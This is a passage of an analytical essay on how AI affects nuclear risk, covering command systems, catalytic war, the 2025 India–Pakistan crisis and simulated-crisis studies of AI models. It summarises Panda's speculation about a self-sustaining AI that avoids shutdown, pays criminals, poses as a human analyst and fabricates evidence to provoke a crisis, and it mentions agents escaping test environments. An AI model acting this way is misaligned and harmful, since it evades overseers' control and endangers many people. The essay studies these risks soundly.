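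For this reason, the promise to keep a human in charge of launch decisions is less reassuring than it sounds. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but points out that leaders may not know that AI shaped the intelligence they receive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that states may have no way to verify that other states keep their weapons under human control.

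Some American analysts would go further and let machines retaliate if leaders could not. This would give an attacker almost no reason to cut communications, but it would also remove the soldiers who, in Guest's account of Perimeter, could decide not to fire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called automated retaliation highly risky and advised against it. That advice is surely right as long as false alarms are possible.

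### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

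Past reviews may have assumed that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI weakens all of these assumptions. A model can respond unpredictably to situations absent from its training data, such as a nuclear crisis, and an update can change its behaviour after a review. Reviews every few years may therefore be too infrequent, and it would make sense to repeat the relevant checks whenever engineers replace a model.

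By this definition, the reviews mainly serve the "never" half of the always/never rule. A system could pass because it prevents unauthorized launches, yet be unable to deliver a genuine order during a cyberattack. Reviewers would need to examine both abilities, because improving one can weaken the other.

The workshop found that the United States had no agreed guidance for judging proposals to add AI to its command system, or for comparing them with simpler changes. Its report recommends making such comparisons first. If an AI system is meant to give the president more time, for example, a change in nuclear doctrine might do the same with less risk. The Arms Control Association also wants the nuclear powers to discuss automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

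### What outsiders know about the weaknesses

Public sources describe general weaknesses, such as ageing equipment, shared satellites and poorly understood software, but they do not show whether a particular attack would work. The American rules for certifying command equipment are classified, and little is public about modern weapon locks or mobile command posts on the ground. Even the size of the system is uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems, while the workshop's papers give figures of over 200 and over 250. Shanahan says the Air Force alone owns more than 100.

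Most of this information is about the United States, which publishes more than China or Russia. Nobody working from public sources can give a meaningful probability that a cyberattack would cut any country's nuclear forces off from their commanders. Insiders also have gaps in their knowledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

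Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but its effect on a crisis is less clear. Schneider describes an unsettled dispute among scholars, some of whom think a state unsure of its own command system will be tempted to fire before it loses control. Others think uncertainty about what a cyberattack would achieve makes everyone more cautious. Each view could be true of some governments, and the temptation to fire early is probably stronger for a government with few weapons and few backup communication links.

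### Small groups, weak states and great powers

The workshop's participants expected AI to help non-state hackers as well as governments. Criminals can try thousands of companies and rob the least protected, but a group that wanted to disable a nuclear deterrent would have to defeat every link in one heavily defended system at once, including links it did not know existed. An AI model could help the group find flaws in software, but could not easily reveal how a secret network fits together. The group might interrupt one part of the system for a while. Even if it cut off communications for longer, it would have no missiles with which to exploit the gap. The attack would be more dangerous as a provocation, because the victim might blame a nuclear rival. Feeding the system a false warning would also be a more direct way to start a war than cutting off its communications.

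A weak state has some advantages over such a group. It can run an intelligence service for decades, recruit insiders and study one opponent closely. Its best chance would be against a neighbour with few backup communication links and no missile submarines. It would have much less to gain from attacking the United States. If North Korea somehow delayed orders to the American silos for an hour, its warheads could destroy only a small part of the American arsenal, and the United States would still retaliate.

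A great power could combine a cyberattack with jamming, attacks on satellites and missile strikes on command centres, and it would have the forces to exploit a short delay. Another great power would still have submarines at sea, and perhaps a bunker whose crew could launch without orders from the capital. The attack might succeed against a small nuclear state, especially if its ruler insisted on giving every order personally. A ruler who feared this could let local commanders fire if they lost contact, as Eisenhower reportedly did. This would make the country harder to disarm, but an accidental loss of contact, such as from a broken cable, could then start a nuclear war.

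## How a small group could set nuclear powers against each other

A group that could never disarm a nuclear power might still trick one into attacking another. The group would need no nuclear weapons of its own, because the two governments would use theirs.

### Catalytic war in the Cold War and after

American strategists in the 1950s worried that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this "catalytic war," after the chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Hayes explains in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018) that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought the country that started the war would suffer the least damage and so end up stronger relative to the other two.

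The fear faded in the 1960s. The superpowers soon had enough weapons to devastate China as well as each other, so Chinese leaders would have risked their country's destruction if anyone discovered the plot. Hayes adds that the Americans had underestimated how rationally the leaders of a small nuclear power would behave.

This is much less reassuring about terrorists, who have no cities to lose. A group that wants an apocalypse, as Aum Shinrikyo did, does not need to end up stronger than anyone. In 2010 the scholar Robert Ayson, whom Hayes quotes, thought it "just possible" that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could lead to a massive nuclear exchange between states.

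Hayes is particularly concerned about how nuclear governments would interpret one another's reactions. Suppose terrorists set off a nuclear device in a capital city, and the government puts its nuclear forces on alert in case a rival was responsible. The uninvolved rival notices the alert and raises its own. The first government may then take the rival's alert as a sign of guilt, so the crisis could escalate without any further action by the terrorists.

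### Deceiving the warning system or deceiving the leaders

Kallenborn and Ackerman call this kind of plot an "indirect attack" because the terrorists rely on a state's weapons. They describe a technical route and a political one.

The technical route is for terrorists to break into a nuclear command system. At worst, they could launch the weapons themselves, though electronic locks probably stop any single insider from doing so. Kallenborn and Ackerman are less confident about countries with weaker controls than the United States, such as Pakistan. Terrorists might instead trigger a false warning of an attack.

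On the political route, terrorists carry out a "false-flag" attack: they attack one nuclear state and plant evidence that a rival did it. Using a stolen nuclear weapon would make this more likely to work. But if the two states were already close to war, Kallenborn and Ackerman think a large or symbolic conventional attack might be enough.

The two routes differ most in how long the deception has to last. A false missile warning only has to fool people for a few minutes, but creating one requires access to some of the best-protected computers in the world. A bombing is much easier to carry out, but the false evidence may have to survive days or weeks of investigation. AI could help with the harder part of each plot, by finding software flaws for the first or fabricating evidence for the second.

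### Johnson's argument that AI makes both routes easier

The security scholar James Johnson argues that catalytic war deserves renewed attention. Most terrorists cannot obtain a nuclear weapon, but Johnson's *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) argues that provoking a nuclear state is an increasingly accessible alternative. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson accepts that a cyberattack on warning satellites or radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups. AI will probably bring such an attack closer to their reach, and already makes it easier to manipulate what leaders see and hear.

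Johnson expects nuclear commanders to receive more information than they can check and to rely on automated systems to sort it. An attacker could add false information to what they receive. Because cyberattacks are hard to trace, the attacker might even strike two nuclear states at once and leave each to blame the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack".

A false news story in 2016 shows that fooling a minister of a nuclear power can take little effort and no AI. A website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. But a tweet is far less serious than a launch order, and a simple denial exposed the hoax.

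Johnson's own scenarios are fictional. In one, a state hires hackers to release a fabricated video of a second state's commanders planning to attack a third. The third state's intelligence system picks up the video, and its leaders strike first. Such a video would plausibly circulate, but it is much harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear war because of it, and the scenario assumes this without evidence.

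Johnson replies that leaders in a crisis already expect the worst and tend to see what they expect. They may also trust their computers too much. Johnson's earlier paper, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, cites psychological research in which people were slow to trust an algorithm but trusted it more as it proved reliable, even when there were signs that it was wrong. If someone corrupted a warning system that had worked well for years, leaders could therefore be especially likely to believe it.

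### Dumbacher on fabricated video and audio

Deepfakes are convincing fabricated or altered videos, images and recordings. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that one could affect a nuclear decision. When the American warning system detects a threat, officials try to verify it from classified and public sources, which might include satellite data on military bases, foreign news, social media and recent statements by foreign leaders. A deepfake could therefore seem to confirm a false alarm, even if its maker never touched the warning system.

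A deepfake could also reach the American president directly. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes on social media, and that an American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. A president who had just watched a convincing deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

Dumbacher's real examples are less alarming. In 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but Ukraine kept fighting. In 2023 another convinced some people that President Putin had declared a full mobilisation. Both fakes targeted the public, and neither led a government to use force. The idea that a deepfake could make a leader launch nuclear weapons is still untested.

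Deepfakes may also become less persuasive as they become more common. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1 per cent, and then a video appears of enemy commanders ordering one. If fakes are very rare, such a video might appear 20 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 0.1 per cent of the time when none is. The video should raise the leader's estimate to about 67 per cent. But if fakes are very common, such a video might appear 60 per cent of the time before an attack and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. It should raise the estimate only to about 1.2 per cent.

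A leader who reasons this way will be hard to fool with a fake video but may also dismiss a real one. The danger is probably greatest while fakes are convincing and leaders still trust what they see. Intelligence agencies could shorten this period by recording where each image came from. Dumbacher mentions that the American agency responsible for satellite imagery already labels machine-generated reports.

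*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) likewise recommends institutional defences over purely digital ones. This makes sense for nuclear decisions. Software that detects fakes will sometimes fail, but a rule requiring officers to confirm a video with a second source works however convincing the fake is. Dumbacher would also give intelligence officers a set period to check the evidence behind a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States can accept the delay because its submarines could retaliate later.

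### The India-Pakistan conflict of 2025

In 2025 a few gunmen set off a conflict between two nuclear powers, India and Pakistan. On 22 April they killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack and on 7 May struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. The two countries then fought for 88 hours (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, 2026). It was the most serious fighting between them in more than 50 years (Ahuja and White, *The India-Pakistan Crisis Reveals Shifting Geopolitical Realities*, 2025).

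#### What the gunmen wanted

The gunmen's aims are unclear. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack in a message that complained of outsiders settling in Kashmir, but withdrew the claim a few days later. The attackers may well have expected India to retaliate, since it had bombed Pakistan after an attack in 2019. But there is no public evidence that they wanted a nuclear war, or that they used AI.

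The attack is therefore a doubtful example of catalytic war, which a third party has to start on purpose. If India is right that Pakistan orchestrated the attack, the gunmen were not a third party. They also had no need to frame anyone. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) describes India as quick to blame groups based in Pakistan. A plotter who wanted the two countries to fight could rely on that suspicion and would hardly need to fabricate evidence.

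#### Fabricated media

AI played a larger part once the fighting began. Wan's SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) reports that mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated material, some of which supported false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict, possibly to the point of a nuclear confrontation.

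General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said that countering fake news had taken up 15 per cent of the armed forces' time, according to a headline Wan cites. This is good evidence that the fakes were a nuisance, but not that they changed a military decision. Nobody has publicly identified a strike or nuclear alert that either government ordered because of a fake. The broadcasters may also have mattered more than the technology, since a fake reaches far more people once a national news channel shows it.

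The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the amount of false information as unprecedented and says that, after the fighting stopped, it still obscured what had happened. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* notes that neither India nor Pakistan lets AI run its nuclear launch systems. It attributes the danger to conventional weapons that use AI to act faster, which would leave leaders less time to decide, and to attacks that a government can more easily deny.

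#### Strikes near nuclear sites

India's attacks on bases that probably had nuclear roles made the false stories more dangerous, because a Pakistani officer who heard a false report of a strike on a nuclear site would have found it hard to dismiss. Matt Korda of SIPRI told ThePrint that the combination of strikes and false stories "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis".

One disputed incident took place at Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear facility near the city of Sargodha. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, denied that India had deliberately attacked it. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he said India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, to search for radars near Sargodha. He said it may have found none and come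 down on the facility by accident.

The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure and prompt retaliation, and says India launched such an attack in 2025. Chauhan's account does not support that claim. It describes an accident and does not mention AI, and a weapon can home in on a radar signal without it. But Pakistani commanders could not have known at the time that the drone was lost, and an accident at a nuclear facility could look to them very much like the start of a disarming strike.

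#### How the fighting stopped

The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center gives the United States most of the credit for the diplomacy, and President Trump has said that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war". *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, says Trump "had a point". India denies that it needed a mediator.

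Chauhan emphasises Pakistan's request for talks. India kept Sargodha on its list of approved targets even after Pakistan had made contact, because it wanted to strike the final blow and deny Pakistan a "winning note". This was risky because if both governments had insisted on striking last, neither could have stopped.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, attributes the restraint to "mutual confidence". Each government trusts the other not to use nuclear weapons or force it into a humiliating defeat, and both fear a nuclear war. The false reports may even have helped, because a government can stop fighting more easily when its public believes it has won. That is only a guess, and the same reports could have made people demand more attacks.

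Relations between India and Pakistan have stayed poor. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026) reported on 16 October 2026 that Pakistan had promised a forceful response to any attack. If another group of gunmen attacked, the two countries could be as ready to fight as they were in April 2025.

### Why a plot would probably fail

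A plotter can start a crisis but cannot control what leaders do next. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity by any route. They stress that several political and military leaders would each have to react as the plotter wanted. The plot would also have to coincide with severe tension, which the plotter could seldom arrange.

The odds shrink quickly because each step depends on the one before, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of carrying out its attack, a 40 per cent chance that the victim then strikes a nuclear rival, and a 2 per cent chance that the fighting turns nuclear. The chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.4 per cent. If AI raised the chance of a successful attack to 80 per cent and of a retaliatory strike to 60 per cent, the chance of nuclear war would still be only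 about 1 per cent. To raise it much further, the group would have to make the fighting more likely to turn nuclear, which is the step it controls least.

But the last step, from fighting to nuclear war, can also become more likely without the group's help. If leaders were so frightened that any fighting had a 20 per cent chance of turning nuclear, the original plot would have a 4 per cent chance of success. Repeated conflicts also raise the risk. If India and Pakistan fought 20 conflicts like the one in 2025, each with a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 33 per cent. The attackers who set off those conflicts would not need to have planned a nuclear war.

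#### Time to find the culprit

Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, usually improves with time as investigators trace weapons, question suspects and compare intelligence with other countries. India waited 15 days before retaliating for the killings at Pahalgam, which would have given it time to uncover a simple false-flag plot. Such a plot would also require the terrorists to keep silent, although many groups want credit for their attacks.

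However, attribution helps only if a government wants to know who was responsible and accepts the finding. Fifteen days after the attack, India and Pakistan still disagreed about who was behind it. A false missile warning would leave no time for an investigation, so attribution protects far better against the political route than against the technical one.

#### Restraint after false alarms

So far, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have doubted false alarms in time to avoid a launch. Dumbacher recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike, and Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, correctly judged the report to be a mistake. According to the Modern War Institute, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but did not launch.

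Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 tested Russia's restraint. Wan notes that Russian leaders could have suspected Western involvement, although Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States or anyone else beforehand. Some Russian experts and military bloggers spoke of a nuclear response, but officials did not, and Russia responded with conventional weapons.

This record is encouraging, but we should not rely on it too much. There have been few serious cases, and if one had ended in a large nuclear war, few people might be left to study it. The outcome in 1983 also depended heavily on one officer's judgement. Hayes reports that analysts have put the chance of an unintended nuclear war at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, and warns that these estimates have no objective basis. At those rates, the risk over 50 years would be between 5 and 39 per cent.

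Training might make restraint more reliable. Johnson mentions experiments in which people who had learned about the tendency to over-trust machines were less likely to make certain mistakes. It is less clear whether such training would help an exhausted officer with a few minutes to decide.

### Panda's suggestion that AI itself could be the third party

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (September 2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda suggests that the third party in a catalytic war might be an AI system. Panda imagines a system that earns money to pay for its own computing and so keeps running without human help. It would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data centre.

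An AI system could have a reason to cause a crisis between two nuclear powers even if it did not want a nuclear war. If both powers were trying to regulate the computers it ran on, for example, a crisis might distract them. The system might pay criminals to start violence on a disputed border. It might also pose as a human analyst online, build up a good record, and then publish false evidence during a crisis.

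This is speculation, and Panda asks readers to "humor me for a second". Panda cites that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, but says only that self-supporting systems are probably getting closer. Panda also accepts that an AI system whose goals fit human interests reasonably well should not deliberately start a nuclear war. A government with equally capable AI might also expose the false analyst.

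People could also try most of these schemes with ordinary AI models, which is the more immediate worry. A human plotter would have to stay patient for years and could be arrested, while a self-supporting AI system might run copies of itself in many countries. But the AI system would have no more control than a human over how frightened leaders reacted. Even discovering it might not calm them. Panda points out that a government that detected the system during a crisis might believe its rival controlled it.

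## Unstable governments and reckless leaders

A plot to start a nuclear war succeeds only if some government responds by using nuclear weapons, and a few governments might use them without any plot. The term "unstable government" covers three separate dangers: a leader may ignore the threat of retaliation, the government may lose control of its weapons, or it may fear losing them in an attack. Reducing one danger can increase another. For example, a government that fears a surprise attack may feel safer if local commanders can launch, but a disloyal commander could then start a war.

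### Leaders who ignore retaliation

The threat of retaliation deters a leader who believes it and still has something to lose. A ruler who thinks the enemy is bluffing may ignore it, and so may one who expects to die within a week. Some rulers might even prefer their country's destruction to its defeat, as Hitler seemed to in March 1945 when he ordered German forces to destroy Germany's factories, bridges and power stations.

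Governments have often suspected that an enemy was too reckless to deter, only for that enemy to prove cautious. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and socialism would win. Yet once China had the bomb, it kept a small arsenal and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1969 it agreed to talks with the Soviet Union after the Soviets hinted that they might attack its nuclear sites. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons in 1991, but the missiles he fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried conventional warheads. In 2017 the American national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, publicly questioned whether classical deterrence applied to North Korea, which has still not used a nuclear weapon in war.

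Fidel Castro is the most worrying exception. During the Cuban missile crisis he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Castro later said he had known that Cuba would be destroyed. Khrushchev, who controlled the warheads, refused and withdrew the missiles from Cuba.

The good record also covers too few people to prove much. Even if one leader in 50 were undeterrable, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of finding none among 80 leaders.

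AI could make a leader wrongly confident of escaping retaliation, though not indifferent to it. A ruler who has frightened his advisers into silence might ask an AI model for a frank opinion, but the model would be working from reports written by those same officials.

### Madman threats

Some leaders want their enemies to think they are mad. A sane leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal, so seeming slightly unhinged might make the threat more convincing. President Nixon tried this in October 1969. He secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for peace, but the war continued for years.

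Research gives limited support to the strategy of appearing mad. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, compared leaders' reputations for madness with their success in disputes. It found that such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges and sometimes hurt in a crisis, though it could help under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) found modest gains against foreign opponents and significant political damage at home.

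A leader who pretends to be mad to win concessions still wants to live and rule, so the threat of retaliation should deter him. But a rival that mistakes the pretence for real madness might decide that deterrence has failed and attack first.

### Governments that lose control of their weapons

A government that is cautious about nuclear war can still fail to keep its weapons away from less cautious people. In August 1991 Soviet officials who opposed President Gorbachev's reforms held him at his holiday home in Crimea, cut his telephones and took away the equipment he would have needed to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within three days and nobody launched a nuclear weapon, but while it lasted it was unclear who controlled the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

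Pakistan is the usual example today. Militants have attacked several of its military bases, including the Minhas air base in 2012. Abdul Qadir Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan has a large force guarding its weapons and says that control is centralised. But it has also built short-range nuclear missiles to use against an Indian invasion, and a commander near the front might need authority to fire them before Indian troops arrived. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that such delegation could let "rogue military officers" release nuclear weapons on their own.

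AI could help thieves to imitate a commander's voice or to search stolen personnel records for guards with debts. They would still need people inside the base and a way to use a weapon without its codes. The government could also use AI to monitor its guards for suspicious behaviour, but false accusations make this difficult. If five of 10,000 guards were disloyal, software that detected 90 per cent of disloyal guards and wrongly accused 1 per cent of loyal ones would flag four or five traitors and about 100 innocent people. Treating all of them as traitors might turn some of the loyal guards against the government.

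### The pressure to use weapons before losing them

A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in an attack has a reason to fire them first, even if its leader is sane and takes the threat of retaliation seriously. Suppose the overthrow of the regime counts as a loss of 100, and firing the weapons would give it a 40 per cent chance of stopping an invasion. Firing first then has an expected loss of 60. If the weapons would survive an attack, the leader loses nothing by waiting to see whether one comes. But if an attack would destroy them all, the expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance of an attack, so firing first has the lower expected loss once that chance passes 60 per cent.

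AI affects this danger more than the other two because it can help an enemy find a small arsenal, or lead the arsenal's owner to believe it could. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, an essay by Yale professor Paul Bracken, describes how AI can combine phone data, satellite images and other sources to track moving targets, including missiles and groups of leaders. Bracken compares this to an insurance company's app that learns a driver's habits well enough to tell when a teenager has borrowed the car.

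Recent wars give weak governments reason to worry. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. American forces used AI to track and assign targets, and hit more than 10,000 of them in four weeks. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but North Korea has them, and its generals have presumably studied the campaign.

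*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists several dangerous ways a threatened state can respond: launching on warning, lowering the threshold for nuclear use, planning to strike first, and giving field commanders authority to fire. It adds that time pressure pushes people towards mental shortcuts, so the leaders with the least time would make the worst decisions.

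North Korea has already taken some of these steps. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a computer or an officer would launch the strike. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, some of the places from which an attack on North Korea would come.

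Kim Jong Un also wants to keep control himself. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November, and the new version strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*; Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The preamble requires the state to conduct its affairs "in accordance with the leader's ideas and intentions" (translation by the Pyongyang Examiner, 2026, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*). But the more the system depends on Kim, the more an enemy gains by killing him, which gives him a stronger reason to arrange for a launch without him.

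A larger arsenal might ease the pressure. Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. After nine years at that rate, it would have enough for roughly 120 to 260 weapons, which would be much harder to destroy in one attack. But it would also have more weapons to guard and more crews that had to stay loyal.

### The people who carry out a launch order

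Even an absolute ruler needs other people to fire a missile. Hitler's order of March 1945 to destroy Germany's infrastructure mostly failed because Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and many local officials and officers obstructed it. In 1974, when Nixon was close to resigning, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order. Schlesinger's authority to do this was doubtful, but a commander could at least have delayed carrying out such an order.

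If a reckless order must pass through five people, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping it, it gets through about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If AI replaces four of them, the order gets through 80 per cent of the time, and if AI replaces all five, nobody can refuse. Real refusals are less independent, since a frightened officer will look to see what the others do. Military forces also plan for refusals. American missile crews back one another up, so one crew's refusal would not prevent a launch.

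The same people also catch mistakes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts a case from the Cuban missile crisis, when a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The warning spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, signalling the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before pilots took off in nuclear-armed interceptors.

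Keeping an officer in the room may not be enough if the officer has learned to trust the machine. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they believed it anyway, then told the researchers they had seen other evidence, though there was none. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told the Bulletin that a future Petrov might not use his judgement, or that there might be no Petrov at all.

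AI Frontiers doubts that political leaders will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because it would be the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. In the United States, a 2025 defence law calls for keeping a human in the loop.

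This argument is persuasive when automation would take power from the leader himself. But a leader who automated the steps below him would gain power, because he would still make the decision and would remove only the people who might refuse to carry it out. A law requiring one human in the loop would allow this if that human was the president. Established states face the same danger, since the American president and the Chinese chairman can order a launch alone. Their officers' willingness to question an order is as worth protecting as the leader's final say. The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because the nuclear states have not agreed on what it means.

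### Threats backed by automated launch

A leader might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. Strategists compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might commit a leader to a nuclear threat in the same way, since the computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal.

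Schwartz and Horowitz tested this by having people in the United Kingdom read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version he keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

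In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share of participants strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The automated threat had no significant effect on support for military spending, which the researchers had expected it to increase.

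A second experiment, with about 1,060 participants, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both, and did not think the automated system was more likely to cause an accident. Even so, their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

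These results suggest that such threats might tempt leaders, but not that they would reliably win a crisis. In the first experiment, 42 to 47 per cent of the public still supported defying Putin. The scenario also removed the hardest step by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. A real leader would have to prove that the system was on and that he would not switch it off. The threat would be little better than an ordinary one if he could switch the system off, but if he couldn't, a false alarm might destroy his country. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a false launch each day, a 30-day crisis would carry a 3 per cent risk of accidental nuclear war.

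An unstable government might still accept that risk, especially if it had few weapons and feared losing its leader. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet Perimeter system as defensive, but warn that a state could also use automation to support aggression. An automated system would also be a better target for anyone trying to start a war between other countries, because they would have to deceive only its sensors.

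Sources disagree about which nuclear states have pledged to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine, including Russia, as having said so in some form. Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such pledge. Neither source lists North Korea as having made one.

### What AI models advise in simulated crises

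Leaders could leave every launch decision to humans and still ask an AI model what to do. Three studies in 2026 tested what advice they might get.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

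According to King's College London, where Payne works, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions or forms of surrender. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a strategy, much as Nixon might have. It won four of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won eight.

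Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a game about a regime's survival, it held back for 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. A ruler about to lose power would be in a similar position, and an AI model might advise escalation.

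Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models simpler questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. The models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. When advising North Korea, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The difference might reflect a prejudice in the models' training data, or the countries' actual policies. It mattered less whether the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option, which added at most eight percentage points.

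Almost all of these recommendations were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher, but it counts whole games, in which two models played to win and had many turns to escalate, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed deterrence by having nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt described the scenario as an academic game. Launching always guaranteed victory, but it was necessary only when the country was losing. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in English in which each model recommended a launch.

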